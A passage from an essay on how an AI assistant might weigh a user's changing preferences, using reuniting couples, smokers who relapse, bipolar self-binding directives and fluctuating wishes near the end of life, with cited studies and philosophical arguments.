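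The tally leaves out Paul's wishes. If both alternate monthly but out of step, Ruth wants a reunion exactly when he doesn't, so giving him a vote would tie the result every month. It would also misdescribe the decision, because no number of Ruth's votes can override his refusal. If being together wins, the assistant should at most help her ask him. The tally also leaves out how each return affects him. For example, he may give up his flat every time she comes back and have to find another when she leaves.

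### An agreement between selves

The assistant could ask what Ruth's selves would agree to instead of letting them vote. Contractarians hold that principles of justice are those that people would accept in a suitable hypothetical agreement. *Prudence and justice* (Bruckner, 2004) extends this method to a single life. In its hypothetical situation, a person's temporal parts with conflicting claims each have a representative who argues for them, and prudence follows the principles the representatives agree on.

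Suppose Ruth rates four arrangements out of 10 in each mood, and that the two moods are equally common.

| Arrangement | When she wants to be together | When she wants to be apart |
|---|---|---|
| Live together | 10 | 2 |
| Separate for good | 2 | 10 |
| Move every month | 5 | 5 |
| Stay a couple in separate flats | 7 | 7 |

A vote between any two of the three options (living together, separating, and keeping separate flats) is tied. But the representatives might settle on separate flats, depending on how they reach agreement. Bruckner considers two models from the debate about justice, and thinks his reasons concerning prudence carry equal weight in that debate.

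In John Rawls's model, the agreement is a choice of principles by people who don't know what position they will occupy and who pay most attention to the worst one. Someone representing one of Ruth's moods without knowing which would choose separate flats, where the lower of the two moods' ratings is 7. In every other arrangement, the lower rating is 5 or less.

David Gauthier treats the agreement as a bargain in which each side knows its interests and accepts a deal only if it is better than no deal. If Ruth would otherwise move every month, separate flats are the only arrangement she prefers to that in both moods. If she would otherwise go on living with Paul, she has nothing to gain from a deal in the mood where she rates living together at 10, so she stays with him. Bargaining can therefore favour the existing arrangement as strongly as a tie-break does. Its advantage is that it only requires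 comparing ratings within each mood, whereas Rawls's model requires comparing a 7 in one mood with a 2 in the other.

Critics of Rawls, notably Ronald Dworkin, objected that a hypothetical agreement doesn't bind anyone, because nobody actually made it. An assistant can partly meet this objection by asking Ruth in each mood whether she accepts separate flats. If she says yes both times, she has actually agreed. Paul still has to agree too, and what they owe each other is a question of justice as well as prudence.

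### When the relationship is violent

Now suppose that Paul is violent. Couples who have broken up and reunited are up to twice as likely to have experienced psychological and physical aggression, according to earlier research cited in *The Role of Psychological and Physical Aggression In Relationship Reconciliation* (Dailey, Hazlett and Brass-Rosenfield, 2022). Dailey and colleagues followed 179 people who had recently broken up, and found that aggression during the relationship was linked to reuniting within six months. One-sided aggression was linked to feeling closer to the former partner after the break-up, and people who felt closer were more likely to reunite.

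Dailey, Hazlett Dalgleish and Brass-Rosenfield found a similar pattern in a four-month survey. On-off partners were more likely to experience severe one-sided violence and control. Three factors predicted break-ups, but only aggression also predicted reunions. The researchers conclude that aggression leads to cycling. Neither study can establish this, since both were observational and something else may cause both the aggression and the reunions. Even without knowing the cause, an assistant can see that a wish to go back may partly result from the violence.

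If Paul reads Ruth's messages or threatens her, the months when she tells the assistant she wants to stay may reflect his control more than her wishes. A tally still counts those months as ordinary votes for being together, whereas election officials would throw out votes cast under threat.

A majority of her wishes over time can't settle the matter, even if she forms them all freely. Suppose that for nine months she wants to be with Paul, but in the tenth he injures her and she wants to leave. Counting each month as one vote gives nine to one for staying, which meets a two-thirds requirement. It would be terrible for an assistant to withhold its help on that ground. Nine good months don't cancel an injury, which may be permanent, so her present wish to leave should be enough, however briefly she has held it.

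The assistant should take more care when she currently wants to return. It can remind her what happened before the last break-up, ask in private whether she feels safe, and put her in touch with a domestic violence service. Leaving can be dangerous too, so she may need a safety plan whichever she chooses. If she goes back, the assistant should remain ready to help her leave again and should not count her return as a reason to withhold that help.

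The assistant's user may also be the violent partner. In the four-month survey, participants who depended more on their partners reported being more controlling themselves. If Paul asks an assistant to help him win Ruth back after she has fled, how many months he has wanted her is no reason for it to help.

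## Smoking: quitting and relapsing

A smoker can crave a cigarette and wish at the same time that she didn't, whereas Ruth wanted to be with Paul in some months and apart from him in others. A smoker can therefore relapse without a change of mind about smoking, so records of how often people quit and relapse can't show how many of them ever changed their minds.

### How many attempts it takes

Health organisations usually tell smokers that quitting for good takes between 5 and 14 attempts. Data from the Ontario Tobacco Survey suggest a much higher number. Interviewers followed 1,277 smokers for up to three years, who made 3,362 serious attempts to quit. Only 170, or 5.1%, lasted a year. Four methods of calculating the average number of attempts needed to quit give very different results from the same survey.

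| Method | Average attempts before a smoke-free year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask successful quitters how many attempts they remember | About 6 | Leaves out everyone who hasn't succeeded, and people forget attempts |
| Give every attempt a 5.1% chance | 19.6 | Ignores that people who have failed before are less likely to succeed |
| Let the chance fall with each attempt during the survey | 29.6 | Treats the first attempt in the survey as the person's first ever |
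| Do the same, but add attempts remembered from before the survey | 142 | Leaves out people who quit easily before the survey began |

The second figure is 1 divided by 0.051. The third comes from a life table, which demographers use to turn death rates at each age into a life expectancy. Here, attempt number replaces age. Smokers had an 11% chance of success on their first attempt in the survey, 5% on their second and less after that. The researchers prefer the life-table estimate, though they think it is probably a little low.

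People who find quitting very hard raise all these averages. By one earlier estimate, 40% to 52% of former smokers succeeded at their first serious attempt. According to slides published by Clean Air Coalition BC, 29% relapse after a smoke-free year.

Surveys miss many short attempts to quit. In *Estimated Failure to Report Unsuccessful Quit Attempts by Type of Cessation Aid*, Perski, West and Brown (2022) estimated how many are missing from surveys in England. They assumed that smokers start attempts at a steady rate and accurately report those from the past week. Smokers reported 232 unaided attempts a month that lasted between a day and a week if the attempts had started in the past week, but 47 a month if they had started three to six months earlier. By their estimate, about 80% of the older attempts were therefore missing. The figure was 97% for attempts that lasted less than a day and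 60% for those that lasted one to four weeks. Forgetting may not explain the whole gap, because smokers were asked for details of only their most recent attempt, and anyone who had tried again since would have left out the earlier one.

Smokers may also decide afterwards that an attempt that failed within hours didn't count. Some researchers exclude such attempts from the start. Santiago-Torres, Mull and colleagues (2023), in *Use of e-Cigarettes in Cigarette Smoking Cessation*, asked participants in a trial of two smartphone apps only about quits of at least 24 hours, although 9% of serious attempts end sooner, according to the slides from British Columbia. An assistant that logged every attempt as it happened would record far more swings than the smoker would later remember.

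When someone relapses and wants to try again immediately, the assistant has to decide whether to encourage her. In *If at first you don't succeed, when should you try again?*, Jackson, West and Brown (2020) studied 823 smokers in England who had tried to quit, failed, and tried again. At the follow-up survey, 13.8% of those who had waited less than three months were still not smoking, compared with 17.5% of those who had waited three to six months and 19.0% of those who had waited six to twelve. These differences weren't statistically significant, and the data were too weak to show whether waiting had a small benefit or none.

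Jackson and colleagues then measured the gap from the start of the failed attempt instead of its end. The success rate rose from 11.7% for gaps under three months to 22.4% for gaps of 12 to 18 months, a significant difference, but they added this analysis only after the main one was inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that each further day of smoking shortens life by four to six hours, so a six-month wait would shorten it by a month to six weeks. On this evidence, the assistant should help her as soon as she wants to try again.

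### Craving a cigarette and changing one's mind

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. He was most interested in one kind of second-order desire, wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves one to act. By contrast, he described a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but doesn't want the craving to lead him to take the drug.

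Frankfurt described three addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to be moved by his desire to abstain, but usually isn't. The willing addict is happy with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him. We can call a desire endorsed if the person wants to be moved by it, and unendorsed if she wants not to be.

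Two smokers, Nadia and Owen, both quit in January and are smoking again in March. Nadia has wanted to be a non-smoker the whole time. She gave in to a craving and wishes she hadn't. Owen has thought it over and decided that he enjoys smoking enough to accept the risk. In June he will think of his children, decide that he was being selfish, and quit again. Their smoking records are identical, but only Owen has a reversing preference in the full sense. Nadia's cravings come and go, but her preference for being a non-smoker stays the same.

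An assistant could tell Nadia and Owen apart by asking each, during a craving, whether they would take a pill to end it. Nadia would take it at once. Owen would see no point, because he wants the cigarette and is content to want it. The economic models of changing taste can't represent this difference. Day's drinker, for instance, has a taste for alcohol that rises and falls, but no opinion about that taste.

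The distinction also helps with Hare's smoker, whose present hope for willpower counted for nothing against the craving he would have in an hour. If he is like Nadia, he will have the craving then but will also still want not to act on it. That second wish is a then-for-then preference too, so Hare's sum has to include it.

It is less obvious why an endorsed wish should outrank an unendorsed one. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are just more desires. If Nadia's craving needs her approval before it counts, her wish to be rid of the craving might seem to need approval too, and so on without end. Watson gave priority to what a person values, whatever the order of her desires. Frankfurt later replied that the series can stop when someone commits herself wholeheartedly to a desire and sees no reason to question it further.

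A more modest argument may be enough for an assistant. Nadia's wish to quit takes her craving into account, since she knows about it and doesn't want to give in to it. Her craving is only for a cigarette and involves no judgement about whether she should quit. An assistant that treated the craving as her decision would ignore what she has already decided. This argument can't show whether Owen's wish in March should outrank his wish in January, because he endorses his wish each time.

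### How the four rules misread a craving

Suppose Nadia has quit smoking and is awake for 16 hours a day. She has six half-hour cravings a day, including one on waking and one just before she goes to sleep. An assistant that treats every craving as a change of mind will make a different mistake under each rule.

Under the now-for-now rule, the assistant buys the smoker cigarettes six times a day. But during a craving she wants both to smoke and not to smoke, and the assistant acts on the wish to smoke, which she would rather not act on.

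Under the duration-weighted rule, the assistant counts 13 hours against smoking and 3 in favour, so it does not buy cigarettes. This is the right result, but for a poor reason. If the assistant also weights by strength, and a craving counts more than 4⅓ times as much as her calm resolve not to smoke, it will buy them. Looking at her whole history could produce an even worse result. If she has smoked for twenty years and spent the last ten wishing she could stop, an assistant that infers her wishes from her smoking will count twenty years of wanting to smoke.

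Under the voting rule that gives each phase one vote, smoking wins by six votes to five, because her day begins and ends with a craving. The margin would be the same if each craving lasted only a minute.

The conditional rule goes wrong in both its forms. In the first, the assistant decides that her wish to quit has lapsed whenever she craves a cigarette, even though she still wants to quit. In the second, the assistant asks how she feels about each life while she is leading it. Withdrawal makes her first weeks without cigarettes miserable, so asking how she feels today will favour smoking. If the assistant instead asks how she regards this life as a whole, she may say that it is awful but that she is glad to be living it.

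If the assistant counts only the wishes Nadia endorses, it should not buy her cigarettes under any of the rules. For Owen, leaving out unendorsed wishes changes nothing, and the rules give conflicting answers, as they did in the nurse's case.

### Smokers who pay to bind themselves

Someone who expects to crave cigarettes but doesn't want to give in has a reason to make giving in more expensive. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested whether smokers would do this and whether it would help them. Staff of the Green Bank of Caraga approached 2,000 smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao and randomly assigned them to three groups. They offered 781 a deposit contract and 603 a choice of wallet cards with pictures of blackened lungs and other harms. All 2,000 got a pamphlet on the dangers of smoking and tips on quitting, and the remaining 616 got nothing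 else.

A smoker who signed the contract opened an account with at least 50 pesos, about one US dollar. For six months she could add money but not take any out, and in most cases a bank employee visited each week to collect deposits. She then took a urine test for traces of nicotine. If she passed, she got her money back, and if she failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it to charity.

Only 83 people signed, 11% of those who received the offer. Their accounts grew to about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in the six months.

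Giné and colleagues estimated the contract's effect by comparing everyone who was offered it with the control group. Those who signed had a stronger wish to quit, so comparing only them with the control group would have mixed the effect of that wish with the effect of the contract.

| | Six months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share passing the test because of the offer | 3.3 to 5.8 points | 3.4 to 5.7 points |
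| Notice before the test | Up to four weeks | A day or two |
| Signers' money at stake | Yes | No |

The ranges come from different assumptions about people the bank couldn't test, who made up more than a third of the largest wave at twelve months. The later result is more convincing, because a smoker could pass the first test by abstaining for a few days. In the control group, 9% to 15% passed at twelve months, so the offer raised quitting by more than a third. But the estimates are only just statistically significant, and Karlan was president of a company that offers such contracts online. The picture cards had no detectable effect.

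Most signers still failed. Of the 83, 54 lost their deposits at six months, and 15 of the 29 who passed then failed at twelve. In an interview three years later, one woman said she had stayed off cigarettes while her savings were at stake and relapsed soon after the one-year mark. She worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes, and she tentatively planned to quit again. She sounds like Nadia. Another woman had quit for two years because of a kidney infection, realised after a meal that she wanted a cigarette, and smoked for six more years before signing the contract and quitting. Her interview doesn't show whether she was like Nadia or like Owen during those six years.

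A signature is also imperfect evidence of what someone endorses. Signers were more likely than refusers to say they wanted to stop now (29% against 16%), but about one in seven signers hadn't told the bank they wanted to stop at any point in their lives. One man originally signed up to save for his wife's cancer medicine. Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered similar contracts for going to the gym in an experiment with 1,248 people, and found in *Who Chooses Commitment?* that take-up partly reflected mistaken beliefs and haphazard valuations of the contracts.

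Later trials confirm that few smokers want to risk their own money. For *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (2015), Halpern, French and colleagues recruited employees of the American company CVS Caremark and their relatives and friends. Some could earn about $800 for quitting. Others had to deposit $150, and would get it back plus $650 if they quit. Of those offered rewards, 90.0% accepted, compared with 13.7% of those offered deposits. After six months, 15.7% of the people assigned to rewards had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 10.2% of those assigned to deposits and 6.0% of those offered neither. But among the minority who would have accepted either scheme, Halpern and colleagues estimate that the success rate was 13.2 percentage points higher with deposits than with rewards.

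The timing of the offer may matter too. In a trial with 311 low-income patients in Connecticut, staff asked 59 smokers at the outset whether they would lock away any rewards they later earned for quitting, and 26 agreed. In another group, staff asked only after people had quit and earned the rewards, and all six refused. Six people are far too few to show much, and the trial found no clear effect on quitting. Still, the result fits the idea that people bind their later selves more readily than their present ones.

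*Incentives for smoking cessation* (Notley, Gentry and colleagues, 2025) pooled 39 trials with 18,303 participants. About 10 in 100 people with financial incentives quit for at least six months, compared with 7 in 100 without. The review found no clear difference between schemes with and without deposits, but the trials varied so much that this comparison is crude.

### The paternalism objection

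The Philippine smokers decided for themselves whether to sign. It is more troubling if somebody else decides which of a smoker's wishes is really hers. Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that people who distinguish a man's "real" self from his actual wishes can coerce him and claim to be freeing him. For example, an assistant built by people who disapprove of smoking could dismiss everything Owen says in March as a product of his addiction.

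Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a related objection in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They criticise economists for writing as if each person had an inner rational agent with consistent preferences that psychological errors keep the person from acting on. If no such agent exists, there may be no fact about what Owen would want without those errors, and anyone who claims to know may be supplying their own opinion.

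Endorsed wishes aren't always the better ones, either. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and is ashamed of the sympathy that stops him. His sympathy is the better motive, though he doesn't endorse it. Smokers also face pressure to say that they want to quit. In the Philippine trial, 72.5% of those offered the contract had said that they wanted to stop some day, but only 17.8% wanted to stop now. Some of those who said "some day" but not "now" may have been telling the interviewer what they thought she wanted to hear.

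One reply is that the assistant can ask the smoker which wish she wants to act on, without judging whether smoking is good for her. It should apply the same test even when her answer is unhealthy. Suppose Owen has told the assistant to ignore the panic he feels at health advertisements, and in March one of them panics him into asking for a place on a course for quitters. The assistant should check with him first, just as it would check with Nadia about cigarettes, because it would be paternalistic to question only the wishes its makers dislike.

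This answers Berlin's objection better than the other two. If Owen has no settled view, asking him may produce one on the spot, and the assistant's wording may influence it. Huck would tell the assistant to help him turn Jim in. That can show which wish Huck endorses, but his endorsement doesn't mean anyone should help him act on it. The assistant should refuse because of what would happen to Jim.

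Another reply is that declining to help someone smoke is much milder than preventing it. If the assistant doesn't order cigarettes, Nadia can still walk to the shop. This reply is weaker if she is housebound and the assistant does all her shopping. A deposit contract is also mild, since it only makes smoking more expensive, by an amount she mostly chooses. In the Philippine trial, those who failed had saved 277 pesos on average, compared with 1,080 for those who passed, which kept their losses down. But someone like Owen, who signs sincerely and changes his mind in month four, loses his money for acting on a wish he fully endorses.

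Even deposit contracts can become paternalistic if others push people into them. The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that Cass Sunstein considers deposits a better way to help people quit, and thinks the challenge is to "nudge" smokers to enrol. Most smokers decline such schemes when free to choose. Some may be putting off enrolling even though they would be glad to have done it, but others may know that they don't want to quit, and a nudge would lead both groups to enrol.

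### A request for cigarettes in week three

The third week is a common time to relapse. In Perski and colleagues' survey, 31% of failed attempts had lasted between 8 and 30 days. Suppose Nadia and Owen quit on the same day, and each told their AI assistant not to buy them cigarettes, even if they asked. On the evening of day 18, each asks it to add a packet of cigarettes to the grocery order. Their earlier instructions raise the same problem as asking an AI model to refuse later requests for fast food, and lack the legal force that some psychiatric patients can give to their own advance instructions.

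The assistant should first ask whether the person still wants to quit. Nadia says she does, but that she can't stand the craving any longer. The assistant leaves the cigarettes off the order, suggests nicotine gum or a call to a friend, and checks on her half an hour later. This doesn't overrule her, because she has just confirmed that she still wants to quit despite the craving.

Owen says he has changed his mind. A craving could make him say that, so the assistant asks what has changed and proposes to hold the order until morning. If he gives the same answer after breakfast, the assistant buys the cigarettes and records a change of preference rather than a failed attempt to quit. Refusing again would put what he wanted eighteen days ago above what he wants now, only because he said it first.

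The assistant can use the overnight delay without deciding which of Owen's preferences is the real one. If he has truly changed his mind, waiting means one evening without a cigarette. If he hasn't, buying the packet could mean going through eighteen days of withdrawal again when he next quits. Repeating the delay every night would amount to a refusal, so the assistant should use it only once per request.

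Either of them might instead refuse to discuss it and tell the assistant just to place the order. The assistant then doesn't know which kind of wish this is. Because both asked it to hold out against exactly this kind of request, it can decline for the evening, say why, and tell them they can cancel the instruction in the morning. Without such an instruction, it should place the order, since an adult doesn't have to explain a legal purchase to an assistant.

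If Nadia buys a packet herself, the assistant asks the next day whether she wants to start again. If she does, it helps her that day.

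## Psychiatric and end-of-life care: treatment wishes that change with the illness

A woman who has told her doctors to treat her in her next manic episode, whatever she says at the time, may end up on a locked ward. She can't get around that decision as easily as a smoker can walk to the shop when an assistant leaves cigarettes off the grocery order. Because the stakes are so high, some countries have laws about which of a patient's wishes doctors should follow.

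Bipolar disorder causes episodes of mania and depression, usually with periods of good health between them. During mania, people have great energy, sleep little and often make reckless plans. Suppose Maya has had four manic episodes. When she is well, she wants to be treated as soon as the next one starts. Once an episode starts, she feels better than she has in years and refuses treatment. Weeks later, she is in debt and wishes someone had stopped her.

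### Consenting in advance to compulsory treatment

In a self-binding directive, a person who is well consents to compulsory treatment during a later episode of illness and instructs clinicians to overrule her if she refuses. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the Homeric hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. The directive is more binding than a smoker's deposit contract because she can't get out of it by forfeiting money.

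Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list in 2017. Of the 932 people diagnosed with bipolar disorder who completed it, 77% thought a self-binding directive was a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against. They also studied the reasons that 565 of the respondents gave.

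| Reason mentioned | In favour (463 people) | Ambivalent (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking is distorted when unwell | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Thinking when unwell is still valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Problems with drafting or using the directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Harm to rights, autonomy or self-respect | Under 1% | 19% | 40% |

One supporter said they were extremely grateful after each episode not to have died by suicide, but in the next episode the same suicide plans returned and seemed like true desires. An opponent enjoyed mania, got important things done during it, and expected psychiatrists to press for a directive that covered it anyway. Many of the practical worries were about directives going out of date. One person feared being bound forever by a controlling family.

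Fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and the question began with a statement that some people think the idea is good, which may have encouraged agreement. People in a severe episode are also unlikely to fill in an online survey, so the 77% mostly reflects the views people hold when they would write a directive rather than during the episodes when it would bind them.

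### The Dutch law

The Netherlands has given these directives legal force since 2008, and a new act on compulsory mental health care, the Wvggz, took over the provision in 2020. The text published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications service, allows anyone aged 16 or over who can reasonably weigh her interests in the matter to draw up a directive with the clinician responsible for her care. They must specify when compulsory care should start and stop, what it may include, how long it may last and when the directive expires. An independent doctor or other approved expert certifies that she can weigh her interests, and she, the clinician and the medical director sign the directive.

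Maya can change or withdraw the directive before it expires, but only by going through the same steps again, including the certificate, so she can't simply cancel it once she is manic.

Few people use the procedure. Dutch courts issued an average of three authorisations a month based on such directives in 2023, up from two the year before, according to the health ministry's monitoring report, *Ketenmonitor Wvggz 2023* (2024). Judges issued 15,655 care authorisations in total in 2023, so roughly one in 430 was based on a directive.

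The government explains the low numbers in the memorandum to a draft bill, Internetconsultatie's *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*. The act doesn't fully set out the procedure, so clinicians apply for an ordinary authorisation to be safe. Using the directive can also take so long that they end up needing the emergency order the patient wanted to avoid. The bill would set out a faster procedure, with a ruling within three working days, and let clinicians start the treatment listed in the application while they wait for the judge.

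Court figures may understate what the directives do. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven Dutch patients with a directive, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. The expert said that for some people, just having a directive brought enough peace of mind to continue treatment voluntarily. One patient had asked for medication as soon as possible, and a psychologist said that waiting for it could double the length of her stay. These interviews can't show how common such benefits are, particularly because the researchers found the patients through their clinicians.

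It is also unclear how early a directive lets doctors step in. A psychiatrist in the study had a patient whose directive was meant to allow treatment before he met the usual test of serious harm. But according to the government's memorandum, the judge checks both that the patient meets the ordinary criteria for compulsory care and that the circumstances he described have arisen. If judges apply those criteria strictly, a directive can speed up and shape treatment but can do little to let it start before the criteria are met.

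### Capacity as a filter on wishes

A person has decision-making capacity if she can make a particular decision at the time. In English law, this means she can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate her choice. A foolish decision doesn't prove that she lacks capacity.

Doctors can leave out any wish that a patient forms without capacity. If Maya lacks capacity whenever she is manic, only her wish for treatment remains and all four rules require treating her, whereas they give different results if her manic wishes are counted too.

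- Under the now-for-now rule, the doctor leaves her untreated during the episode.
- Under the duration-weighted rule, the doctor treats her if she is manic for three months of the year, but not if she is manic for eight.
- Under the voting rule with one ballot per phase, her votes are tied after each episode.
- Under the conditional rule, her request for treatment doesn't lapse when she changes her mind, because she wrote it to apply in exactly that case.

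Under Bykvist's form of the conditional rule, which counts her attitude to each period while she is living through it, whether to treat her depends on how mania affects the rest of her life. Suppose she rates three weeks of untreated mania at 9 a week and the twelve weeks of debt and depression that follow at 2 a week. With treatment, she rates the first three weeks at 1 and the next twelve at 6. The rule then favors treatment, 75 to 51. But if her mania does no lasting damage and she rates the next twelve weeks at 6 either way, the rule favors leaving her untreated, 99 to 75. The opponent in the survey who valued mania might well have ratings like these.

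Unlike all four rules, a self-binding directive gives priority to what she wants when well, however short that phase is and however strongly she feels when manic. The capacity test is supposed to justify this priority, so the hardest cases are those in which she becomes ill but still has capacity.

Such cases could be common, because many directives are meant to start treatment early. Gergel and colleagues found that most respondents described a clear shift in their thinking when they became severely ill, and that only twelve worried about doctors acting while they could still decide. However, one of the ambivalent respondents had sometimes been unwell but perfectly able to make decisions. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) summarises other triggers that researchers have proposed. Doctors could follow the directive whether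 or not the patient has capacity, act once the risk is high enough, or give her long-term values priority over those she holds when ill.

Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, explain that Dutch clinicians must respect a competent patient's wishes unless her life is in danger or she poses a serious risk to others. One official purpose of compulsory care, they add, is to help patients regain their autonomy. On that view, overruling Maya in March may be the quickest way to help her regain the ability to decide for herself in April.

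### May the well self bind the ill self?

Most supporters in the British survey thought only the wishes they had when well were really theirs. Some went further and said they became a different person when ill. That claim is a risky argument for a directive, because nobody can consent to treatment on behalf of a different adult who refuses it. Gergel and colleagues suggest that these respondents may have been exaggerating to distance themselves from their illness.

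The opposing view is that both phases are authentic. One opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human", and claimed the right to make bad decisions. Another thought that a person's feelings in a crisis were valid at the time, and that the directive might be temporarily invalid instead.

*Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) makes a philosophical case for something close to this view. Pettigrew compares a person's successive selves to members of a university department who take turns as head. None of them is the real department, and it is similarly unclear why an earlier self should rule a later one through a living will. As in his book, he allows that past sacrifices may give an earlier self some say, such as over money she saved.

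Pettigrew also separates beliefs from values. Dementia may make someone's beliefs about the results of her choices less reliable, but he doesn't think it makes her values less legitimate. In his view, carers should help her find ways to get what she wants and be very reluctant to impose other aims.

Pettigrew is writing about dementia, but the distinction is useful for mania too. Suppose Maya wants to use her savings to open a restaurant. If she wrongly believes that a bank has promised her a loan, her doctor can correct her without judging her values. If she understands that she will probably lose everything but says that one glorious month is worth it, Pettigrew's argument gives the doctor a reason to hesitate.

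After mania, unlike in advanced dementia, the earlier self comes back. In Pettigrew's terms, the manic Maya is like a head of department who serves for three weeks and spends ten years of the budget. Her well self can fairly object to that without claiming to be the only real Maya. But this objection is a clearer reason to protect her savings than to medicate her. A directive that gives Maya's bank cards to her sister might prevent most of the harm while leaving Maya free to enjoy the mood. Someone who values mania but fears depression could write a directive that covers only depression.

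The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the idea of impaired decision-making capacity and wants countries to abolish involuntary treatment, but it also supports people's right to plan ahead. Maya's plan is to have involuntary treatment, so a country can't both abolish it and follow her plan. Gergel and colleagues think their results count against the committee's position. The results show that many patients don't regard all compulsory treatment as a violation of their rights, but they don't establish whether Maya's consent in January makes it acceptable to restrain her in March.

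*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, by Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, reviews the academic arguments for and against these directives. According to King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives*, the researchers want pilot schemes in which patients get help drafting a directive, doctors follow it only after assessing capacity, and there is independent review. Such pilots could also record what patients think of their treatment several months after an episode and again during the next one.

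### A will to live that rises and falls

A patient's wishes about treatment can also change while she keeps her capacity. The psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and colleagues showed this in *Will to live in the terminally ill* (1999). They asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to mark their will to live on a 100-millimetre line twice a day. Only patients who were mentally and physically fit enough took part, and they made up 29% of those admitted during the study.

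For each patient, the researchers recorded the typical and largest changes between ratings taken a fixed time apart. The typical change was under 10 millimetres at every interval, but the largest changes were much bigger.

| Time between ratings | Largest change, averaged over patients |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | 33 mm |
| 24 hours | 36 mm |
| 7 days | 49 mm |
| 30 days | 68 mm |

Will to live therefore changed little over most half-days, but the average patient had at least one in which it moved by a third of the scale. A change that large isn't necessarily a reversal, since a patient who drops from 95 to 62 may still want to live. Most of these patients may not have been considering an assisted death. Depression, anxiety, breathlessness and general wellbeing best predicted the ratings, and their relative importance changed over time.

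In a newer study from Portugal and Spain, *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* (2025), 107 palliative care patients rated their will to live once a day for 30 days. Some patients' ratings were fairly stable, while others' fluctuated substantially. The ratings were correlated with every symptom the researchers measured. This gives a doctor good reason to treat breathlessness or depression before concluding that a patient has a settled wish to die, although it doesn't prove that the symptoms caused the changes.

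A capacity test can't determine which wish to follow when a patient's wishes fluctuate. She may understand her illness equally well on the evening she wants to die and the morning she wants to live, and so pass the test both times.

### Requests that have to last

Most laws on assisted dying therefore add a requirement about time.

| Jurisdiction | Requirement about time |
|---|---|
| California | Two spoken requests at least 48 hours apart, and a written one |
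| Belgium | Several conversations over a reasonable period, and at least a month after the written request if the patient isn't expected to die soon |
| Canada | At least 90 days for the assessment if death isn't reasonably foreseeable, and no fixed wait if it is |

In 2021, Canada dropped its ten-day wait for assisted dying for people near death, and California shortened its 15-day wait in 2022. Some patients had died or lost capacity during the longer waits.

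These requirements resemble the duration-weighted rule, but a wish only has to last long enough to meet them, not longer than the opposite wish did. A seventy-year-old who had always wanted to live can qualify after wanting to die for far less than seventy years. A requirement to repeat a request is even weaker. A patient who wants to die every evening and to live every morning could meet it, however long the wait between requests, if the doctor always visits in the evening.

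Suppose Ingrid has ten days left, though nobody knows this. She wants to die on days 3, 7 and 8 and to live on the other seven. For each requirement, the results below assume that a doctor acts at the end of the first day on which she meets it.

| Requirement | When she dies | Later days on which she would have wanted to live |
|---|---|---|
| A wish to die that day | Day 3 | 5 |
| Two requests at least 48 hours apart | Day 7 | 2 |
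| A wish to die on three days running | Of her illness | 0 |
| More days of wanting to die than to live | Of her illness | 0 |

The last two requirements keep her alive on three days when she wants to die. That may seem acceptable in her case, but a patient who wanted to die on two days out of every three would never meet the three-day requirement, and would spend most of her remaining life waiting. Before choosing how long a wish must last, a doctor would do better to ask the patient what she wants at different times of day and find out what her bad days have in common.

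### When one choice ends the alternation

In the calendar of S and T, a move to the wrong city lost the woman some months, but the assistant could move her back. If a doctor helps Ingrid die on day 3, none of her later time-slices will exist, including those that would have disagreed. The usual ways of scoring the rules then give the now-for-now rule an absurdly good score, because dying on day 3 takes one switch and leaves no later days that go against her current wish.

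The voting rule has a related problem, because the result determines which time slices exist to vote. If Ingrid dies on day 3, the slices from days 4 to 10 never exist. Bykvist's form of the conditional rule has no rating to use for death, because Ingrid can't have any attitude to being dead once she is dead. The doctor could instead count death as zero and add up her ratings of the remaining days. If she rates good days at 6 and bad days at −8, the ten days total 18. If she rates bad days at −20, they total −18, which favours dying even though she wants to live on seven of the ten days. One could accept that answer only after trying everything to improve the three bad days.

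Worse, an assistant that followed a running tally could end a patient's life while she was asking to live. If she wanted to die on Monday and Tuesday but to live on Wednesday, the count on Wednesday would be two to one for dying. The laws in California, Belgium and Canada all rule this out. They require a wish to die to last, but they let the patient withdraw her request at any time, with immediate effect.

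With a self-binding directive, by contrast, doctors override what the patient wants now. Irreversibility helps explain the difference. If doctors treat Maya when they shouldn't, she can complain and rewrite the directive when she is well, but if they wrongly leave her untreated, she may die or ruin herself. If they wrongly keep Ingrid alive for a day, she can ask again tomorrow. In both cases, it makes sense to lean towards the option that leaves the patient able to choose later. This is only a tendency, since Maya may never get over being held down and injected, and Ingrid can't get back a day spent in severe pain.

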